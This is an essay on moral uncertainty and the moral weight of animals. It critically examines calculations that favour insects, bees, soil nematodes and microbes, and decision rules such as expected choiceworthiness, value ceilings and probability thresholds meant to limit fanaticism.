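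Even if the same thing has value on two theories, though, they may not share a unit. Tarsney imagines someone called Clara, who believes that pleasure is the only good if there are objective moral facts, and that otherwise morality consists in pursuing whatever we happen to value. Pleasure has value on both views, but on such different grounds that there is no reason to think it has equal value on both. Similarly, if someone is torn between Kant's view that people matter because they reason and Bentham's view that they matter because they suffer, a person's value may not be the same on both views.

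The lack of a common unit, which Hedden raised as an objection to weighing moral doubts at all, prevents only some comparisons. Tarsney argues that being unable to compare theories in some cases is no reason to stop comparing them where they share a unit.

### Human experience as the unit

St. Jules once thought that the problem ruled out such comparisons for animals. He now argues that most of our doubt about animals' moral weight is factual, and that human experience gives us a unit. We know how bad a migraine is because we have had one. If we learned that people have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, or that a different brain chemical produces pleasure, our own pain would matter just as much. When we ask how much a chicken's pain matters, we are asking how much of what we know from our own experience also occurs in chickens.

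He compares this with the discovery that ice is water. Someone who valued water would learn that the world contained more of it, but a glass of water would be worth the same as before. If we discover that chickens suffer intensely, we should add their suffering to the total without changing the value of ours. St. Jules credits Derek Shiller and Adam Shriver with treating the problem as uncertainty relative to what we experience directly.

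The same idea explains why the Moral Weight Project largely avoids the problem. Every model in the project gives humans a welfare range of 1 and assumes hedonism and equal weight for equal welfare. The models differ on whether neurons or behaviour are better evidence of how intensely an animal feels. That is a factual question, and a human's worst pain feels the same whichever model is right. The project can therefore average the models using the human as the unit, whether or not it weights the models correctly.

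This defence assumes that there is a fact about how intensely a shrimp feels. If there is none, and the models only reflect different ways of deciding what to call intense, averaging them is more like averaging moral views. The problem also returns if we go beyond the project's assumptions. Suppose that a chicken's welfare range is 0.3 of a human's on hedonism, that counting friendship and knowledge as well would triple the human range without changing the chicken's, and that the two views are equally likely. If the human range is the unit, the chicken's range is 0.3 or 0.1, which averages to 0.2. If pleasure is the unit, the chicken's range is 0.3 on both views and the human range is 1 or 3, which averages to 2, so the ratio of the averages is 0.15. The choice of unit matters much less here than in the first example because the two theories disagree less.

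St. Jules accepts that there may be several human units. If we think a certain pain is equally likely to be twice or half as bad as having a certain wish frustrated, each would seem 1.25 times as bad as the other on average. He proposes comparing humans and chickens separately in terms of each such experience, then combining the results with a rule that needs no common unit. Chickens could still get a fair amount of weight. Suppose that, however strong a moral reason is for a human, it is at least half as likely to apply to a chicken with at least a hundredth of that strength. A chicken then has at least 0.005 of a human's expected weight, whichever human experience we use.

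### Whether an alien could use its own unit

Suppose we meet intelligent aliens, and both species agree that the aliens' suffering is equally likely to be half as bad or twice as bad as ours. If we use our own suffering as the unit, the aliens' suffering is 1.25 times as bad as ours in expectation. If the aliens use theirs, our suffering is 1.25 times as bad as theirs. Each species would therefore give priority to the other, even though they agree on the odds and both want to reduce suffering impartially.

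St. Jules accepts this result. He argues that the two species have different evidence, because neither knows what it is like to be the other, and that their ideas of suffering may also differ.

A commenter on St. Jules's essay replies that the policy is predictably wasteful. Two people might agree, for example, that bed nets are equally likely to be twice as good or half as good as deworming pills. One then studies bed nets and the other studies deworming, and each becomes 10% more effective at what they studied. If each uses the familiar treatment as the unit, each will think the other treatment is 1.25 times as good and will give up the 10% to switch to it. They would have done better to agree beforehand not to switch. St. Jules suggests that they could trade, but the commenter points out that they might lose contact.

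The commenter thinks the mistake is to keep treating both possibilities as equally likely after learning something. If you open your envelope and find $100, you should reconsider how likely the other is to contain $50 or $200, given how much money you expected anyone to put in. Similarly, we should compare how bad suffering turned out to be with how bad we would have expected it to be before we had felt any. If ours is surprisingly intense, an alien's is more likely to be milder than ours.

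St. Jules doubts that we could choose such expectations without being arbitrary. That seems right, since nobody remembers a time before they felt anything. But then he has no reason to think the odds should still be even once we know our own pain.

Another commenter denies that feeling pain gives us reason to assume that it is equally bad on every theory of welfare. An unfeeling robot could interview people and learn that a broken arm is ten times as bad as a stubbed toe. But it would not be surprised to hear that a stubbed toe scored 1 on an absolute scale of badness, or a thousandth of that. The commenter thinks we are in the robot's position when we compare theories. If suffering grows with the square of the number of neurons, for example, humans may suffer far more than if it grows in proportion to that number. St. Jules replies that we are not in the robot's position, because the theories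 are attempts to explain pains whose badness we already know.

Chickens have no opinion about how much humans matter, so they can't propose a rival unit as the aliens do. St. Jules considers asking what an impartial reasoner with a chicken's feelings would say, but finds this speculative and weird. Still, the complaint about waste doesn't depend on whether the other species can calculate. If fixing the unit by one's own experience is a mistake when both species can do it, we need a reason to think it isn't also a mistake when only one can.

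### Multiplier arguments

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated that campaigns for better treatment of hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top charities for people, if a year of a chicken's life counts as much as a year of a human's. If the human year counts 10 to 100 times as much, the estimate falls to between 100 and 1,000 times. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes these figures to support moving money to animals.

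One could argue from figures like these that if the campaign has even a 10% chance of doing 1,000 times as much good as bed nets, it does at least 100 times as much on average. By this reasoning, a donor would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the multiplier was wrong before choosing the nets.

We can test this reasoning on two equally good charities. Each has an even chance of doing 1 or 100 units of good per pound, independently of the other. There is a 25% chance that the second charity does 100 times as much good as the first, so by this reasoning it is at least 25 times as good on average and we should switch to it. But by the same reasoning, we should then switch back. In fact, switching gains 99 units per pound in a quarter of cases, loses 99 in another quarter and makes no difference in the rest.

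The argument goes wrong because it multiplies the probability by a ratio and leaves out how much the other option is worth in the remaining cases. The table uses invented numbers to show how this can change the choice between hens and bed nets.

| Option | Value in the 10% case | Value in the 90% case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen campaign | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Bed nets, if people's value is constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
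| Bed nets, if people are worth more in the 90% case | 1 | 200 | 180.1 |

The campaign does 1,000 times as much good as the nets in the 10% case, whichever row we use for the nets. It wins easily if a child's life is worth the same in both cases, but the nets win if a child's life is worth more than about 111 times as much in the 90% case. A donor might believe it is worth 200 times as much if her alternative to hedonism is a view on which people have a dignity that chickens lack and a child's life matters far more than the pleasures in it.

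She would need a reason to think that the stakes for people rise that much, but someone who uses the multiplier argument also needs a reason to think that those stakes stay the same. There usually is such a reason when the doubt is about facts, such as what animals feel. We can put a 10% chance that shrimps feel pain as intensely as we do directly into the calculation, because a child's malaria is just as bad whatever shrimps feel.

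We shouldn't reject a comparison between theories just because it lets an unlikely theory dominate. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the blast would ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that this possibility would have dominated any calculation about the test, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. Likewise, if a moral theory really does put more at stake, the comparison should reflect that.

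Multiplier arguments can also favour large animals. Moral weight might grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Tomasik notes that on extreme versions of this idea, a person with 0.00001% more neurons than everyone else would matter more than all other humans combined. St. Jules considers whether a brain contains many overlapping conscious systems, each of which counts separately. If the number of these systems grew fast enough with the number of neurons, even a small credence in this view could give one whale more expected weight than all living humans.

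Someone can reject multiplier arguments and still give priority to animals. Carl Shulman, who suggested the two-envelopes comparison to Tomasik in 2013, is not persuaded by the Moral Weight Project. But according to *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, he still favours additional spending on animal welfare over Open Philanthropy's other grants in global health and wellbeing, because animal welfare gets so little money.

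## Calculations that put the smallest creatures first

Small creatures usually outnumber large ones, so the argument from uncertain minds gives its strangest results for the smallest creatures. The four calculations below put insects, bees, soil worms and microbes ahead of larger animals or people. All four multiply a small value by a large number, but they depend on different inputs, and some are much easier to overturn than others.

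### Ants and yayflies

Sebo builds up to the rebugnant conclusion from Parfit's original puzzle, starting with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Many people would prefer a world of two million people with 999,999 units each, since everyone is nearly as happy and there is almost twice as much pleasure. If we keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, every step except the last increases the total, and we end up with an enormous population in which everyone has a single unit. If one unit is about what an ant can enjoy, the same number of ants could have about as much pleasure in total.

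Sebo doesn't say how many ants it would take. Schwitzgebel gives a worked example in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), using an insect from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*. Yayflies are gnats engineered to spend their few hours of adult life in ecstasy. Schwitzgebel makes four assumptions:

- There is a 0.1% chance that yayflies are sentient.
- If they are, the average yayfly enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime.
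- A hundred million yayflies can hatch every day for the resources that it takes to sustain one person.
- A person lives for 100,000 days, which he rounds up to keep the numbers simple.

Over one human lifetime, the expected pleasure of the yayflies, measured in human lifetimes, is:

0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, but his inputs multiply to ten thousand. On these numbers, we should breed yayflies rather than sustain a person, even with a 99.9% chance that the yayflies feel nothing. He invites anyone who finds this wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. A commenter replies that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because anyone who thinks that promoting welfare is very important and that more welfare is always better may also have to accept it.

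The weight of a millionth for an insect applies to a whole lifetime's pleasure, so it is less cautious than it seems. A millionth of 100,000 days is 2.4 hours, so Schwitzgebel is assuming that a yayfly enjoys as much in its short life as the average person does in 2.4 hours. If an adult yayfly lives for four hours, each of those hours is worth 60% of an average human hour. That might be right for an insect designed for ecstasy, if small brains can feel as intensely as large ones. But if an hour of its joy were worth only a millionth of a human hour, the yayflies' expected pleasure would fall from 10,000 human lifetimes to about a sixtieth of one, and we should sustain the person.

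Schwitzgebel's example therefore depends on the weight, but Sebo's own version does not, because he stipulates that there are enough ants for their total pleasure to exceed the people's. If each ant turned out to feel less pleasure than we thought, we could imagine more ants.

### Microbes that might feel and AI systems

Sebo thinks the real test for utilitarians is a being with, say, a 0.000001% chance of being sentient, rather than a 10% chance. In one of his examples, we can create some number of mammals, 10<sup>18</sup> times as many insects, or 10<sup>24</sup> times as many microbes. The microbes outnumber the insects by a million to one, so we should create the microbes rather than the insects if a microbe's expected welfare is more than a millionth of an insect's. We should create them rather than the mammals if it is more than 10<sup>−24</sup> of a mammal's.

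He thinks it rash to say there is no chance that microbes feel anything. He finds it more plausible that their expected welfare might be so low that even these numbers can't make up for it. That may well be true, but nobody has evidence that would distinguish an expected welfare of 10<sup>−20</sup> of a mammal's from one of 10<sup>−30</sup>, and the choice between microbes and mammals depends on which is closer to the truth.

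AI systems raise the same problem. If humanity spreads beyond Earth, it could build space stations where people and animals live, or large solar-powered networks of artificial minds that feel pleasure. Sebo expects that the networks could hold a much larger population. Even if each artificial mind was less likely to be sentient than an animal, and could feel less, there might be enough of them that their total expected welfare would be greater.

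Sebo says that utilitarians should accept these conclusions in theory. In practice, he asks them to count the effects on small animals when they judge farming, deforestation and development, but he doesn't tell them to breed ants. Creating more of these animals counts for or against a policy depending on whether their lives are good or bad.

This could change how utilitarians judge climate change. A warmer world might contain more small animals and fewer large ones, so if small animals have good lives, warming could increase total welfare in the short term. Sebo calls this only a possibility. He adds that warming could still be bad overall because it endangers humanity, which might otherwise create far larger happy populations later.

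He also considers whether we can ignore microbes because we don't know how to help them. He thinks this might work if we had no knowledge or power at all, but if we have even a little of either, microbes enter the calculation and might change the answer. He recommends learning more about small animals and building the political will to help them. He also thinks utilitarians should give weight to rights, virtues and relationships in practice, which may mean not making high-stakes decisions by utilitarian reasoning alone.

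### Honey and chicken

People can act on the second calculation at breakfast. In *Don’t Eat Honey* (2025), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that honey is by far the worst of the commonly eaten animal products, at least in expectation. The argument uses these figures:

- Eating a kilogram of honey causes over 200,000 days of bee farming, while eating a kilogram of chicken causes 23 days of chicken farming.
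- A day of a farmed bee's life is 10% as unpleasant as a day of a farmed chicken's, before allowing for how intensely each can suffer.
- Bees suffer 7% as intensely as humans on Rethink Priorities' median estimate, and about 15% as intensely on the mean.

Bentham's Bulldog concludes that a kilogram of honey is over 500 times worse than a kilogram of chicken. We can check this by dividing the 200,000 bee-days in a kilogram of honey by the 23 chicken-days in a kilogram of chicken, which gives about 8,700 bee-days for every chicken-day. Counting each bee-day as 10% as unpleasant as a chicken-day reduces the ratio to about 870.

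The last step is to adjust for intensity. The 7% compares bees with humans, so we need to convert it to a comparison with chickens, whose median estimate is 33.2% of the human range. A bee's range is therefore about 21% of a chicken's, which makes honey about 183 times worse than chicken. Using the mean of 15% for bees makes it about 393 times worse, though comparing a bee's mean with a chicken's median isn't quite fair. Both figures are below 500, which would require bees to suffer about 19% as intensely as humans.

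The mistake makes little difference to the conclusion, since 183 is still a very large multiple. The conclusion also holds if bees are given much less weight. A bee has about a million neurons, and on Grilo's figures a chicken has more than 200 million. If both are sentient and their welfare ranges are proportional to their neuron counts, a kilogram of honey is still about four times worse than a kilogram of chicken.

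Several commenters pointed out, though, that people eat much less honey than chicken. If a serving is 20 grams of honey or 200 grams of chicken, the multiple falls from 183 to 18 with Rethink Priorities' medians, and from 4 to 0.4 with neuron counts. With neuron counts, then, a serving of honey is less bad than a serving of chicken.

### Whether farmed bees have bad lives

The 10% figure is much less well supported than the others. Bentham's Bulldog describes poorly insulated hives, parasites, stressful inspections, long journeys and beekeepers who take so much honey that the bees starve. About 30% of hives die over the winter. These are reasons to think many bees suffer, but they don't establish how unpleasant an average bee's day is. One commenter thought a day of a bee's life could reasonably be 0.1% as bad as a day of a broiler chicken's. With that figure and the medians, a kilogram of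 honey is less than twice as bad as a kilogram of chicken.

*Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually*, by a former colleague of the Rethink Priorities researchers, gives three main reasons to think that farmed bees probably have more pleasure than suffering in their lives. If so, the 200,000 bee-days count in favour of honey, and a utilitarian should want people to eat more of it.

- Worker bees are sterile and pass on their genes through the colony, so evolution has probably made foraging, nursing and building comb feel rewarding. The worst outcome for a worker's genes is the collapse of the colony, which most workers never live to see.
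- Beekeepers need healthy bees to pollinate crops and make honey, so they feed them, treat their parasites and keep them warm.
- A colony that dislikes its hive can leave, which a caged hen can't do.

The argument from evolution is plausible but weak, since pain could also drive a bee to work hard. The essay concedes that this is logically possible, and relies on evolutionary reasoning mainly because there is so little other evidence. A colony's freedom to leave shows at most that the hive is no worse than the alternatives it can find, which may all be bad. That freedom is also limited, because beekeepers often clip the queen's wings.

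A beekeeper who commented on *Don't Eat Honey* disputed its description of hives. He wrote that 25–50% of wild colonies die, and nearly 75% in their first winter, so a 30% loss is comparatively low. He also doubted the figure of 200,000 bee-days per kilogram of honey, because his bees had made 30 pounds in a week. If his hive held about 50,000 bees, that was roughly 26,000 bee-days per kilogram. But bees must also live through weeks with little nectar, so one good week doesn't show that the yearly average is wrong.

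Giving up honey may not help farmed bees, even if their lives are bad. *Eating Honey is (Probably) Fine, Actually* points out that many beekeepers earn more from pollinating crops than from honey, so they might keep nearly as many bees if people ate less honey. If they kept fewer, wild pollinators might replace the missing bees, including solitary insects that may have worse lives. The calculation in *Don't Eat Honey* assumes that every kilogram of honey we give up prevents 200,000 days of bee life and that no other insects replace the bees.

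The claim that honey is the worst product also depends on which products we compare it with. Bentham's Bulldog says that honey accounts for 97% of the days that animals spend in the honey, chicken, cow, sheep, turkey, duck, pig and goat industries. A commenter who checked the source found that it leaves out shrimps and other marine animals. Another commenter, who accepted most of the argument, ranked shrimps above honey in a list of foods that cause the most suffering.

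Other readers dismissed the 15% figure for bees as absurd. They may be right, but a lower figure would only make honey less bad. Whether honey is bad at all depends on whether bees have bad lives and on what happens when people stop buying honey.

### Worms under the savanna

Vasco Grilo estimated in 2025 that GiveWell's top charities benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit people. The animals are nematodes, mites and springtails (tiny relatives of insects). The charities affect them only as a side effect of saving people, who need food, because farming changes how many animals live in the soil. The following figures come from a slightly different version of his calculation.

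1. A dollar given to the charities adds 0.0157 years of human life.
2. Each person in a low-income country uses about 8,700 square metres of farmland, so the dollar adds about 137 square metres of farmland for a year.
3. A square metre of cropland has about 1.73 million fewer soil animals than the tropical grassland it replaces. The dollar therefore prevents about 237 million years of soil-animal life.
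4. Each of those years is slightly bad for the animal, by about 0.0000047 of a healthy human year.
5. Preventing them is worth about 1,110 healthy human years. The benefit to people is only 0.0123 healthy years, so the soil animals gain about 90,000 times as much.

Nematodes account for about 93% of the effect. Grilo calculates how bad a year of a nematode's life is from two estimates. He puts a nematode's welfare range at about 6.7 millionths of a human's, extrapolating from Rethink Priorities' range for silkworms using numbers of neurons. He also assumes that an average nematode's life is 67% as bad as a fully healthy nematode's life is good, a figure he got by asking Gemini, Google's AI model.

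A reader put the same question to ChatGPT and got positive values for all three kinds of animal. Grilo replied that he had little trust in anyone's estimates of these values. He thought the broad conclusion would hold for any clearly negative value, and that most people who work on wild animal welfare would expect the value to be negative. But no one has measured whether a nematode's life is good or bad, and the conclusion reverses if the value is positive.

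### How the advice reverses

Grilo used a very wide range for the quality of a nematode's life, from about −5.7 to +4.3 on a scale where a fully healthy nematode's life has a value of 1. This gives a 58.7% probability that nematodes have bad lives, and therefore that having fewer of them is good. The probabilities for mites and springtails are even closer to 50%.

The table uses his estimates of a dollar's effect, measured in healthy human years. The last column keeps all the numbers the same but supposes that soil animals' lives are as good as he assumed they were bad.

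| Use of a dollar | Effect on intended beneficiaries | Effect on soil animals if their lives are bad | Effect on soil animals if their lives are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | +0.012 | +1,110 | −1,110 |
| Campaigns for chickens raised for meat | +1.67 | +765 | −765 |
| Buying beef | +0.0002 | +420 | −420 |
| Replacing meat in British school meals | +0.89 | −4,980 | +4,980 |

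If soil animals have bad lives, we should save children, keep meat in school meals and buy beef, which Grilo says we should ideally throw away so that nobody eats less meat as a result. If they have good lives, saving a child does about 90,000 times as much harm as good, and we should protect grassland and promote plant-based meals. The effects on people, chickens and cows barely affect the advice in either case. Because Grilo's range is symmetrical, the advice changes if the probability that nematodes have bad lives drops from 58.7% to just under 50%.

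A second unknown can also reverse it. Grilo first assumed that farmland has fewer soil animals than the land it replaces. He later found studies suggesting that farmland may have as many nematodes as forests and other natural land, or more. Suppose the odds are even that farmland reduces the number of nematodes. The probability that more farmland helps them is then:

(0.587 × 0.5) + (0.413 × 0.5) = 0.5

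The probability is 50% however confident we are that nematodes have bad lives.

The results also depend on which species are counted. Using welfare ranges close to those in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Grilo also tried counting only ants and termites, which have more neurons than the other soil animals. GiveWell's top charities still did well in this calculation, but campaigns for chickens now did more harm than good. Those campaigns increase the feed that chickens need, and he estimated that the extra farmland would contain more termites.

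### Whether we may leave the worms out

Grilo argues that it is a mistake to ignore a large effect because it is almost as likely to be good as bad. Suppose a programme to reduce meat-eating is certain to do farmed animals 1 unit of good. It also has a 30% chance of doing soil animals 1,000 units of harm, a 20% chance of doing them 1,000 units of good, and a 50% chance of barely affecting them. The expected effect on soil animals is −300 + 200 = −100, so the programme does 99 units of harm on average.

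The arithmetic is right, and someone who maximises expected value can't leave out the worms just because the effect on them is uncertain. However, the −100 comes entirely from the difference between 30% and 20%. Someone with good evidence for those probabilities should act on them, but nobody has such evidence about nematodes. If both probabilities were 25%, the expected effects on the soil animals would cancel out and the programme would do 1 unit of good.

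Fischer, who led the Moral Weight Project, answers that people can use its welfare ranges without having to put nematodes first. They can reject the rule that we should always maximise expected value, and he assumes many of them do. He adds that the project's models were meant for animals for which there is good evidence of sentience, and that we shouldn't apply them to animals whose sentience falls below some threshold of plausibility. He also accepts other principled reasons for focusing on larger animals, such as the belief that progress for the smallest animals must begin with victories for larger ones, but he doesn't accept mere dislike of the thought of the smallest animals as a reason.

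Fischer also tried to show that the project's method doesn't guarantee high numbers for very simple animals. He supposed that nematodes had a 0.5% chance of being sentient and probably showed 5 of 80 behavioural traits, which gave them a welfare range of about 0.00027. Grilo pointed out that this was about 40 times his own estimate, so using Fischer's figure would make the effect on nematodes even larger. Lower probabilities of sentience therefore aren't enough to support Fischer's answer, which has to rest on his refusal to apply the models to nematodes.

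It is reasonable not to apply a model to cases it wasn't built for, but this leaves the project without an estimate of nematodes' weight, which may still be more than zero. Nematodes and silkworms have almost the same estimated probability of sentience, so anyone who draws a line between them needs a reason to draw it there, or a decision rule that ignores small probabilities.

Wladimir Alonso, who studies animal pain at the Welfare Footprint Institute, makes a different objection. He doubts that ants or nematodes can suffer intensely, and he denies that a long enough period of mild pain adds up to a short period of agony. Grilo, by contrast, thinks that a billion animal-years of suffering at a billionth of some intensity are exactly as bad as one animal-year at that intensity. If Alonso is right, no number of slightly unpleasant nematode lives can outweigh a child's malaria. We can accept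 this objection without knowing whether nematodes' lives are good, but only if we reject the premise that suffering simply adds up.

Grilo has since become much less confident. *Soil invertebrates*, a topic summary he last edited in April 2026, emphasises how uncertain we are about the intensity of these animals' experiences. If an animal's welfare range is proportional to its number of neurons, which he now thinks most likely, GiveWell's top charities affect soil animals about 40 times as much as they affect people. Across the exponents he considers reasonable for the number of neurons, the effect on soil animals could be anything from about a hundred-thousandth of the effect on people to 11 billion times as large. He now recommends research on soil animals but does not recommend changing land use to help them.

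### Microbes and the value of being alive

In Sebo's example, we are unsure whether microbes feel anything. Another argument for putting them first applies even if they feel nothing. Suppose someone has a 1% credence that being alive is enough to give a creature moral standing. Bacteria are certainly alive, so her uncertainty about their standing is entirely moral.

Earth has roughly 10<sup>30</sup> bacteria and similar microbes and about 8 billion people, which is more than 10<sup>20</sup> microbes per person. If the view that being alive is enough to matter morally has a 1% chance of being right, multiplying by that chance still leaves more than 10<sup>18</sup> microbes per person. Even if a microbe were worth only a billionth of a person on that view, microbes would outweigh humanity about a billion times over. Humanity would come first only if a microbe were worth less than about 10<sup>−18</sup>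 of a person.

The result depends much less on the 1% than on how much a microbe would be worth if life were enough for moral standing. Even if her credence were one in a billion, microbes would still outweigh people unless each was worth less than about 10<sup>−11</sup> of a person. Someone who accepts that life is enough can think that all living things matter equally, or that a bacterium matters only infinitesimally. If all living things matter equally on that view, and a person keeps her ordinary value, then at a credence of 1%, someone who kills a million bacteria by washing her hands does as much expected harm as someone who kills 10,000 people.

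She also needs a common unit for her two theories. Suppose her main theory is that only sentience gives a being value, so a person has a value of 1 and a microbe has 0. Her other theory is that every living thing has equal value. That value could be 1, which would raise microbes to the level of people, or it could be a tiny value for bare life, which would lower people to the level of microbes. The table compares the two versions, using an invented value of 10<sup>−20</sup> for the second.

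| Version of the view that all life matters equally | Expected value of all microbes | Expected value of all people |
|---|---|---|
| A microbe and a person are each worth 1 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 8 billion |
| A microbe and a person are each worth 10<sup>−20</sup> | 100 million | 7.9 billion |

Microbes come first in one row and people in the other, even though her credence is 1% in both rows and a microbe and a person have equal value in both versions of the theory. She would need a reason to prefer one version, and she is unlikely to have one if her credence is 1% only because she can't quite rule the theory out.

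Weatherson, Harman and Hedden would stop the calculation earlier. On their view, if being alive isn't enough for moral standing, then microbes that feel nothing have no moral weight, however likely anyone thinks it is that being alive is enough. Their objection doesn't apply to Sebo's argument about microbes, because whether a microbe feels anything is a factual question.

Even someone who accepts the calculation would not know how to act on it, because the idea that a living thing matters for its own sake doesn't settle whether we should create more living things. If the world is better with more living things in it, she should leave a pan of soup out for a week so that bacteria can multiply. If moral standing only gives her a reason not to kill, she has no reason to leave the soup out, but if she does, she has a strong reason not to boil it afterwards.

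### Number, weight and sign

We can sort the calculations by asking what would reverse each one. In the table, "sign" means whether the effect is good or bad.

| Calculation | What it depends on | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Sebo's ants | Number | Nothing, as long as welfare adds up and we can imagine more ants |
| Schwitzgebel's yayflies | Weight | An hour of a yayfly's joy is worth less than 0.006% of an average human hour |
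| Honey | Sign | Farmed bees have good lives |
| Soil animals | Sign | Nematodes have good lives, or farmland has more of them |
| Microbes, if life is enough for standing | Weight | A microbe is worth less than about 10<sup>−18</sup> of a person |

Larger numbers strengthen only some of these arguments. If there were ten times as many ants or yayflies, the case for putting them first would be ten times as strong. But we do not know whether saving a child does nematodes good or harm, and if there were ten times as many nematodes, the effect would be ten times as large and we still would not know whether it was good or bad.

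## Decision rules that limit the pull of unlikely minds

Fischer replied to the nematode calculations that nobody has to maximise expected value. But we would still need some way to decide, and the alternative rules philosophers have proposed also have awkward implications. Several of them prevent microbes from dominating our decisions. It is harder to find one that does the same for shrimps, and one common form of caution strengthens the case for shrimps.

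### How expected choiceworthiness becomes fanatical

The best-known rule for moral uncertainty copies the rule for uncertainty about facts. It tells us to choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the moral reason for it if that theory is true. Let *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on be someone's credences in the theories, and let CW<sub>1</sub>(*A*), CW<sub>2</sub>(*A*) and so on be the choiceworthiness of act *A* on each. Then:

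expected choiceworthiness of *A* = *c*<sub>1</sub> × CW<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + *c*<sub>2</sub> × CW<sub>2</sub>(*A*) + …

In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) describes a woman who could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She has a credence of 1/3 in Kant's ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying scores −100, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which telling the truth scores 1 and lying scores 2. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of (1/3 × 10) + (2/3 × 1) = 4, and lying has −32. By this measure, she should tell the truth even though she thinks lying is more likely to be right, because much more is at stake if Kant is right.

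That seems sensible, but the same sensitivity to stakes can hand a decision to a theory that she almost entirely rejects.

| Act | Moderate theory (credence 0.99999) | High-stakes theory (credence 0.00001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | About 15 |

The rule favours the second act, although she is 99.999% sure that the first is right. For example, the high-stakes theory might be that all living things matter equally, and the second act might save a great many bacteria. Letting a very improbable but enormous value decide what to do is called fanaticism. The classic case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return, which he can always increase to offset your distrust.

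Infinite values make the problem worse. Some theories forbid killing absolutely, which can naturally be read as making it infinitely bad. Any credence in such a theory would then outweigh every finite consideration. If a person also has some credence in a theory on which the same act is infinitely good, the act's expected value is undefined and the rule can't be used to evaluate it.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule. They reply that fanaticism is also a problem for decisions under uncertainty about facts, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker goes through the main proposed solutions and argues that none transfers easily to moral uncertainty.

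### Putting a ceiling on value

If no outcome could be worth more than 100 units, a one-in-100,000 chance of any outcome would be worth at most a thousandth of a unit, and the mugger could not make up for the low probability by promising more. But some theories that people take seriously, such as classical utilitarianism, have no upper limit on value. In classical utilitarianism, each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before, so the mugger could still sway anyone with even a little credence in it. A limit is also hard to justify morally. Bradley Monton points out that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from what we do, and that each of them matters as much as those we have already counted. Similarly, a shrimp's pain is no less bad because a billion other shrimps are in pain.

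We could instead leave the theories unchanged and limit how much their scores can influence us. Baker illustrates this with the function *U*(*x*) = 100 × tanh(*x*/100), which hardly changes small scores but never goes above 100. It reduces the score of 1,000,000 in the table to 100, so the first act now wins by 9.97 to about 5.

This is a drawback when the stakes are high on both sides. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which one act is worth 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which another act is worth 10,000. The first act has ten times as much at stake and nearly the same probability of being right, so she should presumably choose it. But the function turns both scores into 100, so the second act has the higher expected score, 51 to 49.

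We would also need a limit on how bad an outcome can count, and this limit encourages risk-taking. Someone who treats the suffering of a trillion animals as hardly worse than that of a billion has little reason to avoid a risk of increasing the number from a billion to a trillion. Since the argument for shrimps is mostly about suffering, the limit would make us reckless about the suffering that worries people who accept the argument.

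Finally, we may be unsure whether to use a ceiling at all. If we have some credence that we should count stakes in full, the stakes are far higher on that view, so weighing the two rules by their stakes brings fanaticism back. Baker suggests we might avoid this by saying that we should follow the correct decision theory, even if we are unsure which one it is. This resembles Weatherson's view about morality but applies only to decision theory.

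### Risk-weighting, knowledge and equal say

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory lets cautious people give less weight to the chance of better outcomes, for example by squaring the probability. A chance of one in 100,000 then counts as one in 10 billion. The high-stakes theory in the table would then no longer determine the decision, but a theory with high enough stakes still would. To prevent this for every such theory, we would have to treat small probabilities as zero, which has other problems.

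Another approach, knowledge-first decision theory, lets us ignore whatever we know to be false, even if our credence in it is slightly above zero. You know that the mugger has no magical powers, so you can keep your wallet. Someone who knows that bacteria feel nothing could likewise ignore the possibility that they suffer. We can't ignore shrimps on these grounds, because nobody knows that they feel nothing.

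We also don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Baker compares a theory with a second version of it on which everything matters a thousand times more. The two versions agree about what we should do and why, so we can't tell them apart by the usual ways of testing a moral theory. We might reject the second version just because its stakes are too high, but we would probably also have rejected it if they had been very slightly lower and just within the acceptable range. Our judgement could therefore too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge.

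The last remedy is to rescale the theories, as we did earlier by giving each one the same distance between its worst and best outcomes. Statistical normalisation instead equalises how much each theory's scores vary across the available options. If there are only two options, the gap between them becomes the same size on every theory, so we choose the option favoured by the theories with more total credence. This keeps unlikely theories from making us put bacteria first, but only because the size of the stakes no longer affects the choice.

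Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. After normalisation, bowling has as strong a claim on her time and money as famine relief. Most of us would think she should give much more to famine relief, because failing to do so is very bad if Singer is right, while failing to relax is hardly bad even if Dudeism is right.

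Normalisation also does little to reduce the weight given to shrimps. It limits the influence of moral theories, but whether shrimps feel pain is a factual question that arises within each theory. A utilitarian who is certain of her ethics has no other theories to normalise against, so she will still multiply a 10% chance of sentience by a hundred million shrimps.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

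The simplest remedy is to treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. That would exclude both the mugger and Sebo's imagined being with a 0.000001% chance of sentience.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that this kind of rule has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose we are certain to do a modest amount of good. Someone offers to multiply it by a thousand if we cut our chance of success by 1%, from 100% to 99%. This swap looks like an improvement, and so does repeating it. After 2,000 swaps, our chance of doing any good is about two in a billion.

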